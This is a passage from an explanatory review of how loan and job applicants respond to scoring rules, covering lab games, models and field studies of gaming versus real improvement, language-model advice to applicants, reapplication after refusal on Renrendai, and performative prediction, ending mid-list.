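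In another session, purple workers overtook green workers and stayed ahead for the rest of the game. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the new average cost of 50 cents looked low to purple workers, whose average had been 75 cents, and high to green workers, whose average had been 25 cents. Someone who followed the investment rule would ignore past costs, so this is a sign that people's past affects their willingness to invest even when it doesn't affect the payoff.

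The groups also changed places in the classroom version that Fryer, Goeree and Holt (2005) present in *Experience-Based Discrimination*. According to *Statistical Discrimination*, Veconlab's introduction to an online version, class games commonly end with no colour effect. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) confirmed in *Discrimination in the Labor Market* that the standard game doesn't systematically produce discrimination. The single session with a lasting gap therefore shows only that early disadvantage can persist.

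The evidence for persistence is stronger in Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021), *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*. In their game, the worker chose whether to invest and the firm chose whether to hire, without knowing each other's choice. There was no test. The table shows the worker's and firm's payoffs, where $c$ is the cost of investing.

| | Firm hires | Firm does not hire |
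|---|---|---|
| Worker invests | Worker 1,800 − $c$, firm 1,600 | Worker 1,000 − $c$, firm 1,200 |
| Worker does not invest | Worker 1,400, firm 400 | Worker 1,200, firm 1,200 |

A firm should hire a worker if it thinks the chance that she has invested is more than two-thirds. If investing costs 100, a worker should invest if her chance of being hired is better than even. Both do well if the firm expects the worker to invest and the worker expects the firm to hire her, but if neither expects this, they are stuck with 1,200 each.

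The game had four stages. In the first, purple workers' costs were so high that investing never paid. In the second, all workers had the same costs. In the third, firms received a subsidy for hiring purple workers, and in the fourth, the subsidy ended. Throughout, players could see recent investment and hiring rates for each colour.

In almost all sessions, firms still hired purple workers significantly less often after costs became equal, and purple workers invested less. The subsidy nearly closed the gap while it lasted, but the gap returned afterward. A subsidy that lasted twice as long left some improvement, though the groups remained clearly unequal. Even a subsidy so large that firms should always hire purple workers had no lasting effect.

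Dianat and colleagues also asked players what they expected others to do, and found that firms' beliefs about purple workers hardly changed. For example, a firm that thinks a purple worker is 50% likely to have invested won't hire without a subsidy, because it needs a likelihood of at least 67%. A subsidy of 400 would lower that requirement to 33%, so the firm would hire even though its belief hadn't changed, and would stop hiring when the subsidy ended.

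### What the hiring games vary

Being sure of a job can weaken or strengthen a worker's reason to invest, depending on the kind of hiring game. In Coate and Loury's model, investing helps a worker get hired, so she has no reason to invest if the employer will hire her anyway. In Dianat and colleagues' game, investing is worth most to a worker who is sure of the job. They report that Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd, using a design close to Coate and Loury's, found that workers invested more after a preferential hiring policy ended than while it was in place. In Dianat and colleagues' own game, purple workers invested more while the subsidy lasted.

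A guaranteed approval could weaken or strengthen the bakery owner's reason to improve. If she tidies up her finances only to get the loan, the guarantee would remove her reason to do it. But it would give her a reason to take a course in running a larger kitchen, if the course is useful only with the new ovens.

The hiring games vary three things that the loan experiments hold fixed. In the hiring games, the cost of investing differs between groups or from round to round, the benefit depends on what employers do, and the employers are usually people who form expectations. In the loan game, an improvement attempt always cost 5 coins, a step up always added 7 percentage points, and the lender's approval rates never changed. Loan applicants also kept the levels they had gained, while workers in the hiring games decide again each round whether to invest.

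An experiment by Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, is closer to the loan game because, as Dianat and colleagues explain, a computer made the employers' choices. Workers invested more than the theory predicted. Carlin and colleagues attribute this to people giving extra weight to outcomes that are certain (the certainty effect). In the loan game, investing could not make approval certain, since even the top credit level did not guarantee it.

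A disadvantaged loan applicant who moved up a level benefited in the same round, even if others in her group had improved little, because she did not have to overcome a lender's low expectations. By contrast, in the hiring session with the lasting gap, purple workers had to invest more for about ten rounds before employers began to hire them more often.

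## Gaming the score and misreading the rule

Participants in the loan game could raise their credit level only by really improving, but the bakery owner can also game her score. For example, she could borrow money from her brother and move it into the business account the day before the bank checks her balance. That costs her little, but it may not raise her score enough.

### Why applicants near the cut-off gamble

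*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models an applicant who can do nothing, game or improve. Gaming and improving both raise her score by an uncertain amount. Improving costs more, but it tends to raise the score further and also makes her a qualified borrower. She picks the action that adds most to her chance of approval, net of its cost.

In an invented example, approval is worth $3,000. Gaming costs $600 and adds between 0 and 20 points to the score, while improving costs $1,500 and adds between 10 and 30. Every amount in each range is equally likely.

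| Points short of the cut-off | Chance of approval if she games | Average gain from gaming | Chance of approval if she improves | Average gain from improving | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | $1,950 | 100% | $1,500 | Game |
| 8 | 60% | $1,200 | 100% | $1,500 | Improve |
| 15 | 25% | $150 | 75% | $750 | Improve |
| 25 | 0% | −$600 | 25% | −$750 | Do nothing |

An owner who is three points short will probably succeed by gaming the score, with a 15% risk of failure. Improving would make her approval certain but would cost $900 more. Approval is worth $3,000 to her, so the risk costs her only $450 on average, and she chooses gaming. In this example, gaming is the better choice whenever its chance of failure is below 30%, which is the case for anyone less than six points short.

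Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find this gamble just below the cut-off whether improvement is cheap or expensive. The price of improvement mainly affects what people further from the cut-off do. If improvement cost more than $2,100 in the example, everyone who acted at all would game the score. At intermediate prices, people far below the cut-off may also game in the model, because improvement costs too much for a small chance of success, while people somewhat closer improve.

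A lender can get some owners who game the score to improve instead by raising its cut-off. Suppose that at a cut-off of 165, an owner with a score of 162 chooses to game the score and an owner with a score of 150 chooses to improve. If the lender raises the cut-off to 169, the first owner is seven points short and switches to improving. The second owner still improves, though she now expects to gain only $150. If the lender raises the cut-off to 175, she gives up.

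As in the one-round model, some good borrowers also have to spend money on gaming to pass the higher cut-off. An owner with a score of 168, who would have passed under the old cut-off, now spends $600.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove a general version of this result. A lender that anticipates applicants' responses sets a higher cut-off than one that ignores them. Unqualified applicants then game less, qualified applicants game more, and both groups improve more if improving is easy enough. The extra gaming by qualified applicants doesn't hurt the lender, because they repay. The proof assumes, among other things, that unqualified applicants' scores span a narrower range than the one in which improving is the best choice. Without that assumption, a higher cut-off could make the lowest-scoring applicants, like the owner at 150, give up.

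The lender could instead make gaming more expensive. If it checked the average balance over three months, the bakery owner would need her brother's money for much longer. If gaming cost $1,200, only people less than two points short would still risk it, and people who already passed would not have to do anything.

In this model, fairness rules can discourage applicants from improving. A lender that has to approve two groups at the same rate may lower its cut-off for the disadvantaged group. More of that group's unqualified applicants can then gamble on approval with little effort, so fewer of them improve. In simulations based on US credit scores, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that a lender can avoid much of this problem if it accounts for applicants' responses when setting both cut-offs.

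### When a lender can reward honest effort

Sometimes no scoring rule can make honest effort an applicant's best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan work out when this happens for an applicant who divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities, each of which raises one or more of the features the lender sees. The lender can induce a particular mix of activities only if the applicant has no way to reach the same or better features with less effort, and in that case a weighted sum of the features is enough to induce it. If there is an easier way, the applicant will use it and spend the effort she saves on raising her score further.

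Suppose a lender sees a bakery's payment record and its bank balance, and an hour of the owner's time has these invented effects:

| Activity | Payment record | Bank balance |
|---|---|---|
| Running the bakery better | +2 points | +3 points |
| Paying bills with borrowed money | +5 | 0 |
| Moving money in before the balance check | 0 | +6 |

The owner can imitate an hour of honest work with 0.4 hours of the second activity and 0.5 hours of the third. Because that totals only 0.9 hours, gaming is the better option for the owner whatever weights the lender chooses.

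Suppose stricter checks mean that moving money adds 4 points instead of 6. Matching an hour of honest work by gaming then takes 1.15 hours. Honest work can now raise the score faster than gaming, because it improves both features at once while each trick improves only one. For this to happen, the lender must give the bank balance between one and two times the weight of the payment record. If it used only one of the two features, gaming that feature would still raise the score faster.

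### Gaming a phone-based score in Kenya

To apply any of this, a lender has to know how hard it is for real people to game a score. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) measured this in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The researchers built an app modelled on digital credit, in which lenders score applicants for small loans by how they use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Lenders already had trouble with gaming. According to a news report cited in the paper, one man used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

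Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid cash. It recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, and gave participants a new challenge each week. In some weeks they could behave as usual, and in others the app offered a randomly chosen payment for one kind of behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change.

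In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners or intelligent. The researchers randomly varied whether the app used a standard prediction rule or a "strategy-robust" one that accounted for the cost of gaming. They also randomly varied whether the app hid the rule or disclosed it in plain words, with a calculator that showed how much different behaviour would earn. One disclosed rule started at 200 shillings, took off 1 shilling for every ten texts sent and another for every ten evening texts, and added 5 for every ten calls made.

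The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by $\Delta$ actions a week costs a person $\tfrac{1}{2}c\Delta^2$ cents, where $c$ is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. Someone who earns $b$ cents per action should therefore add $b/c$ actions a week. The table gives estimates of $c$ from the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* and shows what they imply.

| Behaviour | Estimated $c$ | Extra actions a week at 1 cent each | Cost of 20 extra actions a week |
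|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 | 7 cents |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 | 7 cents |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 | 96 cents |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 | $2.22 |
| Calls with people not in one's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 | $3.86 |

Calls were much harder to change than texts, and receiving calls was harder than making them, since someone else has to make the call. A lender could not have learned this by asking people. When the researchers estimated the difficulty from hypothetical survey questions instead, texts came out nearly as hard to change as calls.

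*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2018, revised 2020), an earlier version of the paper by Björkegren and colleagues, reports direct measurements of how much payments changed people's behaviour. Participants sent about 25 more texts a week for each cent that a text earned. An extra cent also led them to call 0.5 more people during working hours, or to have 1.2 more weekend calls with people outside their contacts. The response for missed incoming calls was too noisy to distinguish from zero. Still, the Kenyan participants clearly responded to small payments, unlike the British online workers who typed about as much at 3 pence a line as at 6.

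People also differed in how easily they could game the score. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th. These differences harm a lender more than gaming itself does. If everyone sent 30 extra texts, the lender could subtract 30. But if one applicant sends 20 extra and another sends 50, the lender can't separate their skill at gaming from the difference it wanted to measure.

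The strategy-robust rule therefore puts less weight on behaviours that are easy to game and more on those that are hard to change, even if they predict slightly less well when nobody is gaming. For income, the researchers' model predicted that the typical error in the payment would rise from $3.57 when the standard rule was hidden to $3.88 when it was public. With the robust rule, the predicted error was $3.58 when the rule was hidden and $3.59 when it was public.

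In the experiment, Björkegren and colleagues found that disclosing the standard rule reduced its performance by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points), while disclosing the robust rule reduced its performance by 9.3% (standard error 4.2). A lender that expects applicants to discover its rule would therefore do better to plan for gaming than to rely on secrecy. The size of the benefit is uncertain, and the rules were not very accurate to begin with. In the earlier version of the paper, rules based on three phone behaviours explained only about 2% of the differences in income and less than 1% of those in intelligence scores. A lender whose easily gamed features predicted repayment well would lose more accuracy by reducing their weight.

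The experiment was also a deliberate stress test. The researchers discussed with participants how they could change their phone use, and participants had no loan to repay and no reason to hide what they were doing. They could game the score but not improve, because no one could become a high earner within a week. Gemalmaz and Yin's experiment allowed only improvement, so neither experiment shows how people choose when they can do both, the choice that Alhanouti and Naghizadeh model.

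### Misjudging what counts

In the one-round model, applicants who raise their scores to reach the cut-off stop right at it, so scores should pile up there, with a gap just below. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that US credit scores from 2003 show no such pattern at 620, then a common cut-off for loans at the best rates. They propose a model in which each applicant responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. In that model, the lender's best cut-off is lower than it would be if applicants knew the rule exactly, so good borrowers have to do less to clear it.

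The smooth scores may have causes other than misreading the rule. Lenders used different cut-offs and looked at other features too. Applicants may also know the cut-off but be unable to control how far their score moves, as in Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model. Control mattered in New York's high school exit exams, where results used to pile up at the pass marks because teachers could adjust the grades directly. After reforms in 2012 largely removed that power, the pile-up disappeared, although students still wanted to pass.

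Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, tested whether people respond well when they can see exactly how much each feature counts. They asked 100 US participants to advise a relative on a college application that an AI system would score. A bar chart showed the weight of each feature, such as the résumé and the cover letter. Participants had ten hours to divide among the features. Each of the first four hours spent on a feature added 5 points to it, each of the next four added 2.5, and each hour after that added 1.

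| Features in the chart | Participants who found a best split |
|---|---|
| Two, with similar weights | 21 of 27 |
| Four, with similar weights | 14 of 25 |
| Two, with unequal weights | 5 of 24 |
| Four, with unequal weights | 1 of 24 |

When the weights were unequal, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the most important feature. On average, participants spent about two hours too few on it when there were two features and about four hours too few when there were four. In the four-feature version, the least important feature was a LinkedIn profile, and 18 of the 24 participants worked on it even though the best plan was to spend no time on it. When the weights were similar, participants who got the task wrong usually spent too long on the résumé, which had started with a low score.

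Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute most of these errors to a known bias in which people treat large weights as smaller than they are and small weights as larger. But, as the researchers also suggest, many participants may have preferred to spread their effort. Spreading effort evenly works well only when the features count about equally, so this preference would produce much the same results even if people read the chart correctly. Asking participants to state the weights before dividing their hours would help distinguish the two explanations.

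The same misreading can lead loan applicants to opposite mistakes. Suppose a lender weights debt at 70% and bookkeeping at 30% and approves scores of 60 or more, while two business owners believe that both features count equally.

- The first owner scores 40 on debt and 70 on bookkeeping. She thinks her total is 55 and raises both features by 5 points to reach 60. Her real total was 49 and is now 54, so the lender refuses her.
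- The second owner scores 70 on debt and 40 on bookkeeping. He also thinks his total is 55 and does the same work. His real total was already 61, so he didn't need to do anything.

The lender gains from the first owner's mistake if she would have defaulted, but loses a good customer if she would have repaid. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that applicants' misreading of the rule helps a lender when it mostly stops unqualified people from getting through, and hurts the lender when it mostly stops qualified ones. Even a lender that knows about the misreading and adjusts its rule can do worse than it would with applicants who game skilfully.

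The college task was short and hypothetical, and its participants had much better information than the bakery owner. Her refusal notice lists factors without weights, so she may misjudge their importance more than the participants did. But she has more at stake and more time, and she can ask for advice. Theorists have begun to build other biases into their models. For example, *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) uses prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains, losses and risks.

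### Advice from language models

An applicant who doesn't understand the rule can now ask a chatbot what to work on. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They created 1,000 applicants in each of five settings, including loans, and gave the models each applicant's profile but not the scoring rule. The models' output was advice on how much effort to put into each feature, which the simulated applicant followed exactly.

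The loan applicants could change five features. Two, income and debt relative to income, affected whether a borrower would repay. The other three, including the number of open credit lines, could change the score without changing repayment. A unit of effort moved these three features two to four times as far as the first two, so gaming the score was easier.

On average, applicants who followed the models' advice raised their scores and their real qualification about as much as the calculating applicants assumed by the theory, and sometimes more. Those who followed GPT-5's advice improved more than the theoretical applicants in two of the five settings, partly because the theoretical applicants use only an approximation of the rule. The comparison also doesn't subtract the effort needed to raise the score, so a larger rise isn't necessarily a better choice.

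The plans for individual applicants differed more from the theory. The language models spread effort more evenly across features than the theory predicts, and their advice varied more between people with different profiles. Their plans matched the theory best when there were few features. A lender could therefore use the theory to predict how applicants who take such advice would respond on average, but would often be wrong about a particular person. The simulation doesn't show whether real applicants would follow the advice, or whether the newer language models they use now would give the same advice.

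Applicants can also have a language model write the application. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (Cong, Guo and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) studied the likely effect using 231,144 loan requests from 2007 and 2008 on Prosper, a US website where individuals lent money to one another. Borrowers there used to describe themselves and their plans in their own words. Lenders funded 8.4% of the requests, and about 35% of the funded loans ended in default.

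The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the descriptions, then used a model trained on past lending decisions to predict which requests the lenders would have funded. The new texts were longer and more formal, with fewer mistakes, and human readers were more willing to lend to the borrowers. For some groups of borrowers, predicted approval rates rose by up to 6.5 percentage points.

Rewriting a description doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. It made the texts more alike and removed clues that lenders had used to tell good borrowers from bad ones. If lenders had kept deciding as before, the share of future defaulters who got a loan would have more than doubled, rising by 8.3 percentage points, and lenders' return on investment would have fallen from 23.9% to 14.5%.

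Lenders could recover part of that loss by retraining their decision models on the rewritten texts and relying more on hard information, such as debts and missed payments. Cong and colleagues estimate that lenders' return would then rise to 20.6%. These are simulations, and Prosper no longer uses borrowers' descriptions, but any lender that reads what applicants write could face the same problem. Because a rewrite costs almost nothing, the only stable outcome in the model is that every borrower uses one. Borrowers with poor credit records still gain from better writing, but they lose the advantage their own words used to give them. If the bakery owner missed payments only because a flood closed her shop for two months, a convincing letter would do less to distinguish her from applicants with the same record and a worse reason for it.

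## What real borrowers do after a refusal

Caglayan, Talavera and colleagues (2022) studied repeated loan applications on Renrendai, a Chinese website where individuals lent money to one another. Their paper, *What does not kill us makes us stronger*, covers about 600,000 requests posted between October 2010 and October 2018.

Posting a request was free. The borrower asked for between 3,000 and 500,000 yuan (roughly $400 to $70,000), proposed an interest rate and a repayment period, and explained in writing what the money was for. Renrendai gave her a credit score based on the details she supplied and her record on the site, but it left the decision to the lenders. They had up to seven days to commit money, and she got the loan only if they covered the full amount. Otherwise, they got their money back.

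A crowd of people refused these borrowers, and applicants might respond differently to an algorithm. But the crowd relied heavily on the platform's score. People who got a loan on their second try had an average score of 101, compared with 23 for everyone who tried a second time.

### Reapplying after one, two and three failures

Caglayan and colleagues define a discouraged borrower as someone who does not post a new loan request after one or more have failed. This definition is based on behaviour rather than survey answers, but it also counts as discouraged people who borrowed from a relative or decided they could do without the money.

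| Request | People who posted it | Share who got the loan | Share of those who failed who posted again |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 575,965 | 73% | 18% |
| Second | 27,655 | 2.9% | 37% |
| Third | 9,999 | 1.7% | 44% |
| Fourth | 4,330 | 1.2% | Not reported |

People who had failed more often were more likely to try again, but this may be because less persistent people had already quit, not because failure made anyone more determined. Suppose 24% of the people who fail at first have a 50% chance of trying again after any failure, and the rest have an 8% chance. Then 18% would try again after the first failure, 36% after the second and 47% after the third. These shares are close to the real figures, even though nobody in the example becomes more persistent.

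Sorting probably also explains much of the fall in the success rate, from 73% to 2.9%. By the second round, lenders had already funded most of the applicants they wanted to fund.

Caglayan and colleagues report that only 0.7% of applicants who failed at first had a later request filled. By their counts, 1,027 of the 154,783 applicants whose first request failed got a loan on their second, third or fourth try. The 0.7% figure understates the chance of success for someone who reapplies, because it includes 127,128 people who never tried again. Among those who did, 3.7% had a loan by the fourth request, and each repeat request succeeded about 2.4% of the time.

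People waited an average of 77 days before their second request, but a few very long waits raised the average. Half came back within 20 days and a quarter within five. Few borrowers can reduce their debts much in 20 days, so many second requests probably came from people whose finances had hardly changed. After adjusting for other differences, someone who waited 74 days had a chance of success about half a percentage point higher than someone who waited five. Caglayan and colleagues suggest that a quick return looks like a sign of financial distress.

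### Who came back

The table shows how the likelihood of posting again differed between otherwise similar people, in percentage points.

| Difference between borrowers | After one failure | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score 10 points higher | +5 | +5 | +3 |
| Interest offer 1 percentage point higher | +0.2 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| Woman rather than man | −3.6 | −2.7 | No clear difference |
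| University degree | −0.7 | −1.4 (weak evidence) | No clear difference |
| Lives in a major city | −1.8 | −1.9 | −2.2 (weak evidence) |

The credit score mattered most to whether people came back. People who left after one failure had an average score of 9, and those who came back had an average of 23. This fits the payoff-maximising benchmark, in which applicants with better odds stay longer. It doesn't show that people raised their scores between requests, because the comparison is between those who returned and those who left.

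The finding on education is much weaker. Without adjustment, people who came back were slightly more likely to have a degree than those who left (23% versus 21%). Graduates appear more discouraged only when compared with people who had similar scores and made similar requests, and the difference is small.

The evidence that women are less likely to return is stronger. Caglayan and colleagues matched each woman with a similar man and found that women were still 3.5 percentage points less likely to reapply after one failure. Yet lenders were no less likely to fund women who did reapply. The researchers mention low confidence, fear of discrimination and caution about risk as possible reasons, but they had no data on any of these.

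People who returned offered slightly higher interest on average, but lenders were a little less likely to fund repeat requests with higher rates, perhaps because they saw the offer as a sign of risk. People who asked for less money had a much better chance of being funded. Successful second requests averaged about 15,000 yuan, compared with 50,000 for all second requests. Halving the amount was associated with a rise of about 1.2 percentage points in the chance of success, from a base of around 3%.

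Players in the loan game couldn't ask for a smaller loan, because every application was for the same reward. The bakery owner could ask for $20,000 to replace one oven instead of $40,000 to replace them all. This wouldn't make her better at running a bakery, but she would have a smaller debt to repay, so it isn't gaming either.

A refusal may also hurt a real borrower's later chances. Among people who made at least four requests on Renrendai, each earlier failure was associated with a 0.3 to 0.7 percentage point lower chance of success, depending on whether the calculation included their past success rate. Lenders may have held the failures against them or noticed weaknesses that the researchers' data didn't capture. In the loan game, a refusal didn't change the next approval rate.

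### Discouraged borrowers in the United States

US figures on discouraged borrowers come from a consumer survey that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York runs every four months. *Americans see growing risk they'll get turned down for loans* (Tanzi, 2025) explains that the survey counts people who said they needed credit but didn't apply because they expected a refusal. These people may never have applied for credit, whereas discouraged borrowers on Renrendai had all applied and failed, and may no longer have wanted it.

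EMARKETER's *Rejection rates for new credit access tick upward* (2025) reports that 8% of consumers were discouraged borrowers by this definition in October 2025, up from 7.2% in June. This figure can't be compared with the 82% of refused applicants who left Renrendai, because the US share includes everyone in the survey, most of whom had not been refused.

Refusals in the same survey are a better comparison. PYMNTS's *Fed Data Finds Consumers Want More Credit but Not More Cards* gives an application rate of 41.1% for October 2025 and a rejection rate of 24.8%, then the highest on record. These rates imply that lenders had refused about 10% of all consumers. For every five people refused, about four others had needed credit but not applied.

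Credit has since become easier to get. The New York Fed's *SCE Credit Access Survey* (2026) puts the rejection rate over the previous 12 months at 16.1% in June 2026, down from 23.1% a year earlier. The share of discouraged borrowers may have fallen too, but it does not always follow the rejection rate. Between February and June 2025, the rejection rate rose from 21.5% to 23.1%, while the discouraged share fell from 8.5%, a record at the time.

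These figures cover all kinds of lenders, but only consumer borrowers, not businesses. They measure whether people apply, but not how many try again after a particular refusal.

### Trying to raise a real credit score

Two field experiments tested ways to help people raise their scores. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, studied 406,994 customers of Sallie Mae, a US student-loan company. From June 2015, all of them could log in to see their FICO score, the credit score that many US lenders use, along with two reasons for it. The researchers randomly chose about 90% of the customers to receive a quarterly notice by email that the score was available, and the rest got no emails.

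About 21% of the email group looked at their score during the first year, roughly 8 percentage points more than in the control group. After that year, 17.5% of the control group had a recent payment at least 30 days late, and the rate in the email group was 0.7 percentage points lower. The email group's FICO scores were 0.7 points higher on average.

The gain of 0.7 points is small, but it is an average over the whole email group, most of whom never looked at their score and some of whom would have looked without an email. If the emails worked only by getting more people to look, the whole gain came from the extra 8% who looked because of them. On that assumption, Homonoff and colleagues estimate that looking raised a person's score by 8.2 points and cut the chance of a late payment by 9 percentage points. The higher scores lasted through the second year, but by its end the difference in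 late payments was no longer statistically significant.

Looking at their scores seems to have corrected people's view of their own standing. In a follow-up survey, people in the email group were less likely to overestimate their scores but no better at identifying actions that would raise them. Only 3,511 customers answered, so this evidence is weaker. Late payments fell most, by 3.2 percentage points, among people who started with scores between 600 and 638. Those with the lowest scores, many of whom were already 90 days behind on a payment, improved much less.

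This was real improvement, because people paid more of their bills on time. But the participants already had loans, and the experiment did not select people whom a lender had just refused. It suggests that the bakery owner might benefit from seeing her score as well as the reasons for her refusal, but it doesn't show how she would react to a low score right after being refused.

The second experiment tested credit-builder loans, which people take out specifically to improve their credit record. *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* (Burke, Jamison and colleagues, 2022) studied one such loan at a credit union in St. Louis. The lender put $600 in a locked account rather than giving it to the borrower upfront. She then paid about $54 a month for a year, and each payment released $50 to her. The loan cost her about $48 in total, and its reported repayments count towards a credit score like those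 on an ordinary loan.

Burke and colleagues randomly split more than 1,500 members of the credit union who had said they were interested in the loan into two groups. The first went through the usual sign-up process, and the second was told to complete about an hour of online financial education first. Hardly anyone started the course, and staff didn't enforce the requirement, but it still put people off. Within 18 months, 30% of the first group had taken the loan, compared with 12% of the second. Comparing everyone in the first group with everyone in the second therefore shows the effect of easier access to the loan.

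On average, it did not change credit scores. The effect depended on how much people already used instalment loans, such as car loans, that they repay in fixed amounts. After six months, it had raised scores by an estimated 15 points for the third of participants with the least instalment borrowing and lowered them by an estimated 17 points for the third with the most. The second group fell behind on payments more often, mostly on loans they already had. Many of them seem to have been unable to manage another $54 a month, even though they got $50 of it back at once.

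Among people with the same easy access to the loan, those who took it saw their scores rise by 11 points compared with those who didn't. Since easier access had no average effect, Burke and colleagues conclude that the takers were already improving. The same caution applies to any lender that finds better repayment among applicants who sought help with their credit, because some of those applicants would have improved anyway.

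### How borrowing differs from the loan game

In the loan game, an improvement attempt cost almost nothing and raised a participant's score by an average of 22 points in the same round, and no attempt backfired. Student borrowers gained about 8 points from looking at their scores, and easier access to a credit-builder loan had no effect on average. Real borrowers therefore have much less reason to try as often as the game's participants did.

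Real improvement also takes longer. The emails about FICO scores had their largest effect on late payments after 12 to 15 months, whereas half of Renrendai's returning borrowers came back within 20 days. Someone who needs cash for an emergency can't wait a year for a better score. In June 2026, US consumers estimated, on average, a 34% chance that they would face an unexpected $2,000 expense in the next month and a 66% chance that they could find the money.

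Some applicants on Renrendai tried again because they needed money for a particular purchase. After one failed application, people who wanted to renovate a home, pay for a wedding or buy a car were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to reapply than people borrowing for general personal spending. Participants in the loan game, by contrast, had only a small bonus at stake.

Requests on Renrendai were free, so fees cannot explain why most refused borrowers left so soon. In money terms, even a 3% chance of a loan was worth taking, whereas applicants in the loan game needed a 50% chance to break even. But writing a new request takes time, and if a loan is worth 1,000 yuan to someone, a 2.9% chance of getting it is worth only 29 yuan, which may not justify that time. The people who left had lower scores than those who returned, so their chances were probably even lower, and many of these "discouraged"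 borrowers may have judged their prospects correctly.

In the United States, applying repeatedly can lower a person's FICO score, even if the lender charges no fee, because the score takes applications for new credit into account.

Unlike players of the loan game, Renrendai's borrowers could apply to other lenders. China had several thousand online lending platforms at the industry's height, along with informal lenders. People in major cities, who probably had more alternatives, were a little quicker to leave. Caglayan and colleagues could not see applications to other lenders, so they can't say how many people who left Renrendai had stopped looking for credit.

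Real borrowers have no flowcharts to show them their odds of approval, and they can overestimate or underestimate them. PYMNTS reports that 42% of US consumers doubt they could get a new credit card, while lenders turn down only 15% of applicants who don't have an active one. That gap probably exaggerates people's pessimism, because those who expect a refusal, often with good reason, tend not to apply and so aren't counted in the 15%. To find out how many of them are wrong, a lender could assess a random sample of people who hadn't applied and tell them whether it would approve them.

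## How applicants' responses change the lender's data and rule

In Gemalmaz and Yin's loan game, the lender's approval rates stayed the same whatever participants did. A real lender refits its model from time to time, using data that depends partly on its applicants' choices. People who stop applying leave no new records, and those who improve or game their scores change the records they leave. The lender can also observe repayment only on loans it approves.

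Because the lender sees repayments only from applicants it accepts, some of its mistakes last much longer than others. Suppose it lends to any group in which it expects at least 75% to repay. If 80% of new bakeries would repay but the lender thinks only 70% would, it refuses them all and never sees the repayments that would correct its estimate. If it makes the opposite mistake with new garages, it lends to them and the defaults soon show up in its records. Similarly, a discouraged borrower who underestimates her chances may stop applying and never learn that they are better than she thinks.

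### Refitting until the rule stops changing

The theory of performative prediction treats a lender's data as partly the product of the lender's own rule. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the theory, gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and so charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, such as the weight on each feature, and $D(\theta)$ for the population of features and outcomes that results when the lender uses that model. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures the model's error on one applicant's record $z$. A lender that regularly retrains picks the model that would have done best on the data its last model produced:

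$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model, so that the lender has no reason to change it. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that it would itself produce:

$$\theta_{PO}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

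Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In a lending version with invented numbers, half of the businesses are established and half are new. If predictions had no effect, 70% of established businesses and 30% of new ones would repay. But a higher predicted chance of repayment brings a lower interest rate, which makes repayment more likely. Each percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50% raises the actual repayment rate by a quarter of a point, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount.

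The lender starts by predicting repayment rates of 70% and 30%. The actual rates are then 75% and 25%, so the lender refits its model to those figures, which moves the rates to 76.25% and 23.75%, and so on. The table shows where the rates settle and the rates under the optimal model.

| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Established businesses: predicted repayment | 76.7% | 90% |
| Established businesses: actual repayment | 76.7% | 80% |
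| New businesses: predicted repayment | 23.3% | 10% |
| New businesses: actual repayment | 23.3% | 20% |
| Average squared error | 0.179 | 0.170 |

The optimal model's predictions are wrong for both groups, but its average error is lower than the stable model's because its exaggerated predictions push outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. It is optimal only in the sense that it minimizes the lender's loss, and new businesses default more often under it than under the stable model.

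Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

- $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the population, the most that the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The distance between two populations is the average distance one would have to shift the records in one to turn it into the other.
- $\beta$ is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or a record changes.
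- $\gamma$ is the strong convexity of the loss, its minimum curvature. The larger it is, the more steeply the loss rises on either side of the best model, so a shift in the data moves the best model less.

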